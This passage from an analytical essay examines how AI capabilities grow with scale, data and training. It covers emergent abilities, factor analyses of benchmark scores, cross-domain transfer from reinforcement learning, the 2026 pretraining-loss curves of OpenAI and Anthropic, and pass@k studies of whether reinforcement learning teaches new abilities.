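Wei and colleagues included unpredictability in their description of emergent abilities. Whether an ability counts as emergent therefore depends partly on the forecaster's tools, and an ability could stop counting as emergent because someone invented a better measure. A failed forecast is thus poor evidence that anything inside a model changed suddenly.

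The invented example from the start of this section shows how a smooth process can be hard to forecast. Suppose the developer has only models with an answer loss of 2 or more. At a loss of 2, the original curve gives an accuracy of 0.7%. A second curve, equally steep but with its midpoint at a loss of 0.8 instead of 1, gives 0.2%. A test of 100 questions can't reliably distinguish the two. Both curves are smooth, but at 10²¹ FLOP the first gives an accuracy of 65% and the second 40%.

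Real discontinuities can also be predictable. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. In the experiments on invented languages, percolation theory predicted how one threshold would move as the number of words grew. In Howe's small models, the formation of an attention head could be used to predict the ability to copy sequences before it appeared.

Predictions can also fail because of chance. When the random seed determines whether a model acquires an ability, a laboratory can at best predict the probability that it will, and a single large training run can hardly confirm or refute that prediction.

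A laboratory that has missed a forecast could find out why by training several models sized between the largest one used to fit the forecast and the one whose performance it mispredicted. All of these models would need the same data and post-training, and the laboratory would need to use more than one random seed. If the probability of correct answers rises steadily across the intermediate sizes, the forecaster chose the wrong curve or had too little data to fit one. If it jumps at about the same size in most seeds, the result is a real example of sudden change. If the forecast error disappears once the data and post-training match, the forecast failed because the developer had changed the training.

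## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

If capability gains come from scale, a gain in mathematics should usually come with gains in law and programming, but if they come from domain training, it should mostly stay in mathematics. Researchers have tested this by comparing the scores of many finished models, and by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. Comparing scores takes less work because the scores already exist, but it provides weaker evidence about causes.

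### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between models on many tests. The table gives invented percentage scores for four models on four tests.

| Model | History | Law | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 70 | 65 |
| D | 90 | 95 | 70 | 65 |

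Models A, B, C and D average 20, 40, 60 and 80, so D is the best overall. But A and D do better in history and law than in mathematics and code, while B and C do better in mathematics and code. History scores correlate perfectly with law scores, as mathematics scores do with code scores, but the correlation between history and mathematics is 0.667.

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, rescales the tests so that each has a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible. In this table, that sum amounts to the plain average. It accounts for 2 + 2 × 0.667 = 3.33 of the total variance of 4, or 83%, and the contrast between words and numbers accounts for the other 17%. A researcher would probably call the average "general capability", but that name is an interpretation, since the calculation produces only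 the weights.

The result depends heavily on which models are in the table. If the models averaged 35, 45, 55 and 65 and kept the same relative strengths across subjects, history would correlate with mathematics at only 0.11, and the average would capture 56% of the variance. Ability would look much less general simply because the models' average scores were closer together. The choice of tests also matters. If the table included only history and law, one component would capture all of the variance.

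### One factor or several

Published analyses disagree about how many factors there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variance. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and larger models tended to do better on all three factors.

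Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. This is weak evidence against the view that ability tracks loss, because the sample mixed base models with models tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models tended to reason better and predict ordinary text worse, which would lower the correlation. Twenty-nine models are also very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

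Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the mixture by using only base models, 77 of them from 21 families. One component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and three captured about 97%. Within each family, the largest component rose with training compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the model's score on the component, C is compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. Compute explained over 90% of the variation within a family, even for StarCoder, which was trained on code.

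This is probably the best support factor analysis gives the scale account, because it ties the general component to compute and not just to release date. But the models in a family share a training recipe, so the analysis can't show how much of the difference between an old family and a new one comes from compute.

Newer analyses also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which uses the data behind the ECI, puts the figure at about half. The share is probably lower because the tests were more varied, ranging from graduate science to a factory-building game. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look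 more consistent than they are.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results to the choice of models and tests, as the invented table would suggest. There is little doubt about the positive correlations themselves. Epoch AI separately found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so two tests on the same subject, such as mathematics, are typically only a little more correlated than two tests on different subjects.

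### Why scores can rise together without a common cause

Suppose a company has one team that works only on law and another that works only on chemistry, and each raises the models' scores on its own test by ten points a year. Law and chemistry scores will correlate perfectly across the company's models, even though neither team's work helps the other.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, explains why interpreting correlations between test scores is a serious problem for AI. Unlike the people psychologists test for general intelligence, language models are designed to outperform their predecessors, so early models tend to do badly on all tests and later ones well. Models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* likewise warns that correlations will be higher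 when the tested models span a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Scores on different tests may also correlate because the tests draw on overlapping abilities, an explanation the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed for human intelligence in 1916. If 1,000 small abilities varied independently from model to model, and each test drew on a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250 abilities and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. With a few dozen such tests, the largest component would capture just over half of the variance, close to what Epoch AI found, even though there would be no general ability.

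Comparing models from a shorter period should reduce the effect of release dates. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks and found the largest component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. This could mean that reasoning training made models more specialised. But the later group has only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the largest must capture at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated. The 64% could also be lower because strong models bunched near the top of old benchmarks, as in the invented table.

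Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. Finding a general factor in the scores isn't enough to tell these worlds apart. Testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained for might be, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

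### Where progress has been uneven

Some companies' models have a recognisable profile. The second-largest component in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gave positive weights to tests of acting on a computer and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Its statistical significance was borderline, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. Epoch AI took it as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because that focus had not made the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

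Separate indices for mathematics and software have since shown the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' scores on these indices with their general ECI. The models scored above their general ECI in software in most generations, including recent ones. They scored below it in mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point. That gap is small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

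These indices compare models with one another, so they can reveal differences in emphasis between companies but not an emphasis that all companies share. If every company had put most of its reinforcement learning into mathematics, none would stand out. The gap may have narrowed because Anthropic trained harder on mathematics, or because its coding gains had begun to carry over to mathematics.

A model's relative strengths across domains can change without any training. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on GPQA, a science test, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and found a correlation of 0.72. When GPT-5.4 had more computing time to answer, its science score rose by about eight points relative to what its coding score would predict, although its weights were the same. A difference between two domains may therefore come from the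 test conditions.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models' time horizons across domains, measuring task length by how long the tasks take humans. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve using a computer or web browser, horizons were around 50 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, a fiftyfold increase takes just under two years, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind.

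A general improvement would produce similar growth from different starting points, but so would equal effort in every domain. The gap in level may have a fairly mundane cause, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures on its computer-use test to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Self-driving was the clearest exception. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its horizon, compared with about three months for models on mock AIME problems. At those rates, Tesla's horizon would grow 2.3-fold in two years, while the models' horizon would grow 256-fold. But Tesla's system is not a language model, and METR had to measure it by a different method. Its slower progress shows that AI as a whole improves unevenly, but it doesn't show that a language model's gains fail to spread.

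Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and many of the human completion times were estimates. Computer use was the only short-horizon domain included. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training one model with RLVR on mathematics alone and testing it on other subjects before and after. If the model gets better at coding, the mathematics training must be the cause.

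In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate copy on 5,000 conversation prompts. These prompts have no checkable answers, so they scored the responses with a reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
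|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training raised the code score by 24 points, three times its gain in mathematics, which is hard to explain if gains come only from training in the same domain. Conversation training raised the code and mathematics scores by almost as much, so the mathematical content of the problems can't have been essential. Both kinds of training probably brought out abilities that the base model already had. In further tests, most of the gains in domains with checkable answers appeared after training on 1,000 prompts, which is very few for learning to program from scratch.

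For conversation, by contrast, mathematics training helped, but conversation training helped far more. General-Reasoner-4B, another model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval, so more practice with checkable answers evidently did not teach the skills that AlpacaEval measures.

Format can exaggerate such gains, because a base model may solve a problem but lose the mark for putting the answer in the wrong place. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that initially scored 13% on MATH500, largely for this reason. Training it to imitate examples raised its score to 55%, partly by teaching it the format, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. Yin and colleagues checked for this problem in mathematics and found that only 1.8% of the base model's answers combined correct reasoning with a bad format.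 Most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors. The base model may still have lost marks for simpler reasons on the code test.

The training method also affects how much a gain in one domain carries over to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning based on the correct answers for one copy and trained others to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

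| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two methods produced similar gains in competition mathematics, but imitation made the model worse at coding and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also shifted the model's internal patterns and word choice much further from the original. Poor results outside mathematics may therefore depend more on the training method than on the subject. The effect on science is less clear, because GPQA scores rose by 15 points in this study but did not rise in the mathematics run by Yin and colleagues.

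Other experiments found much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with the versions their developers had started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains where the models had been trained with reinforcement learning and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. Results varied widely between models, and one 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere.

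These models came from different developers, so the researchers also trained their own. They gave each copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-based reasoning. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere. It improved at code, but both it and the code copy got worse on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. The gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened as training went on, then levelled off.

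The choice of starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. Yin's and Huan's teams started from base models, which had not yet learned to work through problems when asked a question. Reinforcement learning that taught this habit could help in many subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions, so it had less to gain from learning the habit. When Hu, Zhu and colleagues used a Llama model without that preparation, mathematics training raised scores outside mathematics by 1.4 points. If this explanation is right, gains from the first round of reasoning training should carry over widely, and gains from later rounds much less.

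In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training examples came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the models trained on examples from the same domain. The researchers continued each run until validation scores stopped rising, so that a model still learning the answer format would not distort the comparison.

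They attribute the difference to pretraining. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring those abilities out. Their training includes few logic puzzles, so they must learn new skills to solve them. This explanation fits the results well, and it would mean that both accounts are right, but about different domains. It may also help explain o3's jump on ARC-AGI. The logic training set included ARC puzzles, so if general reasoning practice does little for such tasks, OpenAI's use of the public puzzles in training becomes a more likely cause.

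Separate evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often changes very little. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models with RLVR, then taught copies of the original models to match the trained ones using only a tiny set of adjustments. The copies kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy, although their adjustments could be stored in about a fifteen-thousandth of the space. Adjustments that small have little room for new facts or methods, so they must mostly change how the model uses what it had already learned.

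All these models are small by current standards, and most of the experiments used one domain at a time. Frontier developers train on many domains at once, with far more compute. Training on more domains might give models more general habits, or longer training might widen the gaps between domains.

### General-purpose models doing specialist work

For much of AI's history, specialised tasks needed systems built for them. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Language models changed this. Epoch AI notes that models trained to predict fairly ordinary web text began to take over language tasks that specialised models had dominated, which looked more like the deep world than the contingent one.

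Success in a more distant field would be harder to interpret. Suppose a general-purpose model designs new proteins, and a laboratory confirms that some of them bind to their targets. This would show that the model can contribute to specialist work, but that ability may not come from gains in other domains. Its pretraining data may have included a lot about proteins, and its developer may also have trained it on biological tasks.

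Specialised models might also have helped to choose which designs to test, in which case the success would be due to the new model and the specialised ones together. A fair test would give the same tools to the new model, to an older general-purpose model and to a simple program that runs the tools in order. If the new model did clearly better than the older one, the tools could not explain its advantage. Finding out whether that advantage came from general reasoning or from training in biology would still require the developer's training records.

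### What this means for the scale and domain accounts

The general factor is limited evidence for scale, because developers who improved each ability separately would produce one too. Its link to compute within model families is harder to explain this way. The RLVR experiments also support the claim that later training often draws on abilities from pretraining, at least in mathematics, code and science. But models seem to need specific practice on logic puzzles, and a model trained only on checkable answers remains much worse at conversation, so supporters of scale can't assume that a gain in one domain will carry over to all others.

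Models can improve in domains where developers didn't train them, so the strict domain account is false. A milder version, in which gains shrink as tasks become less like the training, fits fairly well with the spread of gains from mathematics to code but not to law. But *Breaking Barriers* found that training on knowledge-based reasoning improved mathematics, while training on mathematics made knowledge-based reasoning worse. If only similarity mattered, both should have improved. One possible reason for the difference is that base models have a lot of unused ability in mathematics.

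The milder version requires a way to measure similarity in advance, and internal measurements might provide one. Liu and colleagues found that tasks a model represents similarly tend to improve along similar curves during pretraining. They used this to predict the curves of simple combined tasks they had held out, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation. Nobody has shown that the same measure predicts how far RLVR gains will spread, but researchers could test this on the models from these experiments.

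Whether gains carry over affects the cost of future progress. If they spread widely, developers can train in a few convenient domains and expect improvement in the rest. If they don't, models can still improve in every domain, but, as Epoch AI points out, only while developers can pay for each improvement separately.

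## How much improves when compute or pretraining loss is held fixed

Developers often train each new model with more hardware, cleaner data, a revised design and more reinforcement learning, so capability will appear to track any one of these. Holding one cause fixed is therefore the most direct test of the scale account. If models trained with equal compute still improve from year to year, something other than compute must be responsible, and the size of the improvement shows how much it contributes. Comparing models with equal pretraining loss tests the stronger claim that ability depends only on how well the base model predicts text.

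Such a test can't always separate the effect of compute from the effect of training data. In the lute example, the gain required both the compute and the pages of tablature, so a comparison at low compute would have wrongly suggested that the pages didn't help.

### Better data and better designs at equal compute

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated improvements in model recipes from improvements in data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss on a fixed text would have been an unfair way to compare models trained on different collections, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.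 They repeated runs with different seeds to reduce noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using 2025 text instead of 2019 text raised scores as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and using 2025 recipes raised them as much as 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were largely independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If their compute equivalents multiply, 2025 text and recipes together were about 44 times as compute-efficient as those from 2019.

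The data gain comes mostly from quality rather than quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 collection, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, was already large enough for this, with about 9 billion tokens. Later collections draw on the whole web and are filtered much more carefully, in some cases with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. Raw compute therefore explains only part of the progress in pretraining.

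Some of the twelvefold gain may come from training on the test task. A filter that favours text resembling textbooks and quizzes will especially help a small model answer multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead at equal compute nearly vanished once every model had been trained on the format. Patel and Han did not give their models that training, so their result could reflect either better general learning or better preparation for this kind of test.

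The models were also tiny. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which could still be nearly ten million times as much as the largest runs in this experiment. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less at that scale. A small model has little capacity and benefits from training on only the best text, whereas a large one can learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times.

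### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Better designs may matter more in large models than in small ones. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the estimate unexplained.

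Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at several levels of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage was larger in larger runs. When they extrapolated to the biggest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

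The effect follows from the form of the scaling laws. Suppose an old and a new method have these losses, leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove:

L_old = A × C^−a

L_new = B × C^−b

The efficiency gain G is the compute the old method needs to match the new one, divided by what the new one used:

G(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents a and b are equal, and grows with compute if b is larger. In an invented example, b/a is 1.25 and the new method's gain is a factor of 5 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.78, so it reaches a factor of 158 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

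Suppose a laboratory moves from the old method at 10¹⁹ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵. The method gets credit for a factor of 5 if the laboratory changes it first, but a factor of 158 if the laboratory increases compute first, with scale credited for the rest. The final model is the same either way, and neither order is the right one for assigning credit. A gain like this belongs to scale and method jointly, so published percentages for "algorithmic progress" depend on the level of compute at which it was measured.

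The figure of 6,930 is best treated as a rough estimate because it relies on a long extrapolation to 2023. It is still a good reason not to apply Patel and Han's ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 to frontier models. Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by making large runs possible. Without them, training can become unstable as models grow, or the hardware can run out of memory. An innovation that prevents a crash at 10²⁵ FLOP might show no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, because the smaller run would not have crashed without it.

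If better data did drive most of the past progress, its supply matters for future progress, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Developers now also train on model-written text, but Patel and Han did not test how far this can extend the supply.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Before November 2026, outsiders could not compare the losses of OpenAI's models with their benchmark scores. On the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's base model, nearly three years later, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4's. Over much of the same period, scores on the mock AIME problems rose from 1% to 91%. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came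 almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Kaplan used some of the same models in his December reply to Pachocki. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
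| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Like GPT-4o and o3, which scored 22 points apart, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but different scores (130, 133 and 140). Kaplan infers that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. Faisal notes that an industry limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A lower loss still seems to have helped. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a 22-point gain like o3's would have required a loss about 0.06 lower. This estimate is crude because it rests on two models that also differed in post-training, but it suggests that reinforcement learning did more for o3 than the larger pretraining run did for GPT-4.5.

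The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 does not fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more compute on each question, and two models with equal loss on code may not predict other text equally well.

A better reply from defenders of scale than either of these is that reinforcement learning also takes compute, so models with equal pretraining loss can differ in total training compute. If o3 gained 22 points because OpenAI used a lot of compute on another stage of training, scale still contributed to the gain. The figures don't show whether ability depends on total compute across all training stages, because they omit each model's compute for reinforcement learning.

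### The faster fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, the second 7.1 times as steep as the first. The multiple depends on the fitting method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

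Scaling laws make such an acceleration surprising. If loss above the ideal, E, falls as C^−γ, then

annual fall in loss ≈ γ × g × (L − E)

where g is the annual growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Because L − E was also shrinking, effective compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast as before for the loss to fall seven times as fast, unless the new recipe also has a larger γ or a lower E.

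That becomes less surprising if the earlier growth was unusually slow. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then caught up. A model code-named Spud came around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and used hardware it had previously been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

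If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon return to falling at roughly its average rate since GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reported a model at about 0.76, an average fall of about 0.04 a year. That is roughly twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its 2026 rate. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at METR's 2026 rate, but in about a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4.

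Anthropic's curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal system, partly supports the catch-up explanation. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw's explanation predicts a weaker bend for a company that had no long stall, since it would have had less to catch up on. But if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster too, something besides OpenAI's own troubles must also have contributed, such as better hardware or AI systems that help with research.

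### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Another objection is that the test text is code. If developers have recently put more code into their training data, loss on code will fall faster than loss on most other text. An average over a small set of files could be especially sensitive to this. A break in the curve might then reflect a new data mix, which is the kind of change the domain account describes, rather than better prediction in general.

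In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Aether, measured the loss of open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected his results. But he related loss to capability across different companies' open models, so his check doesn't show that OpenAI's series would bend in the same place on other text. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the series measured on several kinds of text.

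Developers can also change a model's loss without changing its abilities. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it can be arbitrarily capable. According to oaoage, Kaplan makes the more practical point that the loss can shift with how a company sets up its training or formats its evaluation.

### Why the capability indices did not bend with the loss

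If lower pretraining loss makes models more capable, capability scores should have risen faster when loss began falling faster in 2026. By a rough conversion based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 index points a year, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 for frontier models. But neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index had a break in trend at that point.

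Techkoll describes an explanation that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed in December. Models may differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses these tokens well can work through more steps, check its answers and try again. Both indices let models use tokens flexibly, so either kind of progress can raise the score. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and more in prediction afterwards. The scores could then have risen steadily even though the source of the gains changed.

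METR calls this a possible explanation in an unfinished research note. It fits the flat loss before 2026 very well, since the reasoning models of that period gained so much from reasoning at length. To fit the later period, gains from token use must also have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster, which would be a big coincidence. Running the same benchmarks on OpenAI's models with a small fixed limit on output tokens would test the explanation directly. If it is right, scores should rise slowly until early 2026 and much faster after that.

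A wrong exchange rate could also explain the same data, as could benchmarks that miss the abilities gained from the latest fall in loss. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics, and an index built from problems with known answers would measure that kind of progress poorly.

### Open models at a given loss

Ivanov estimated how much finished models improve when the base model's loss stays the same. He used 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each he measured the base model's loss on text published after all the models had finished gathering their training data. He also corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

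ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly improvement at fixed loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models had the same pretraining loss but were released 18 months apart, the later one would therefore score about 10 points higher. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Changing details of the method made little difference to this estimate. Larger changes, such as using models from only one company, moved it further, but it stayed within every test's margin of error.

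This is probably the best available estimate of how much progress would remain under a limit on loss. If the estimate applied to the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve their rate of progress. The estimate also supports a position between Pachocki's view and the conclusion that one might draw from the flat stretch in OpenAI's series alone, that pretraining hardly mattered.

The 52% covers more than reinforcement learning, because release date stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, including longer reasoning and training on stronger models' solutions. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so with only 19 models it is hard to separate the effect of the loss from that of the date. If the loss is an imperfect measure of how good a base model is, the formula will tend to count some of the base model's improvement as an effect of the date,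 making the 6.9 too high.

The error could go the other way if loss were actually limited. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would probably spend more on post-training, and a trend from a period when they could do both is weak evidence of how far that would take them. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed frontier models, especially in that situation.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

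If a developer holds the whole base model fixed, anything that improves must come from post-training or from the way the model is used. This leaves the question of whether RLVR teaches the model something new or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers have tried to answer it by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

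pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This measure is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and with k in the hundreds it shows whether the model's usual range of outputs includes a correct solution.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves in many attempts. In an invented example, a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After RLVR, it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt accuracy has risen from 2% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 99% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solves 50%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 35 attempts.

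In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

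Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR training they studied kept the model within the base model's range and narrowed that range. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend its range, plausibly because those solutions contain steps the smaller model might never have produced.

Lucky guesses could inflate the mathematics results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found that the base models usually produced at least one valid solution. The same pattern appeared on programming problems with good tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

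Even so, pass@256 doesn't measure what most users want. Someone who can't check answers can't pick out the one correct solution among 256, so for them a rise from 2% to 80% is a new capability wherever it came from. The results of Yue and colleagues are more useful for explaining the gain than for judging its value.

### Longer training and problems the base model never solves

The models that Yue and colleagues tested may have had too little training to learn anything new. Researchers at Nvidia used prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Such training normally penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. The team periodically replaced that reference with a recent copy, so the model could keep moving away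 from its starting point.

On many tasks, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the original was weakest, above all on logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests, the trained model had little or no advantage over the original when both had many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. This fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that pretraining covered well and has to teach the rest.

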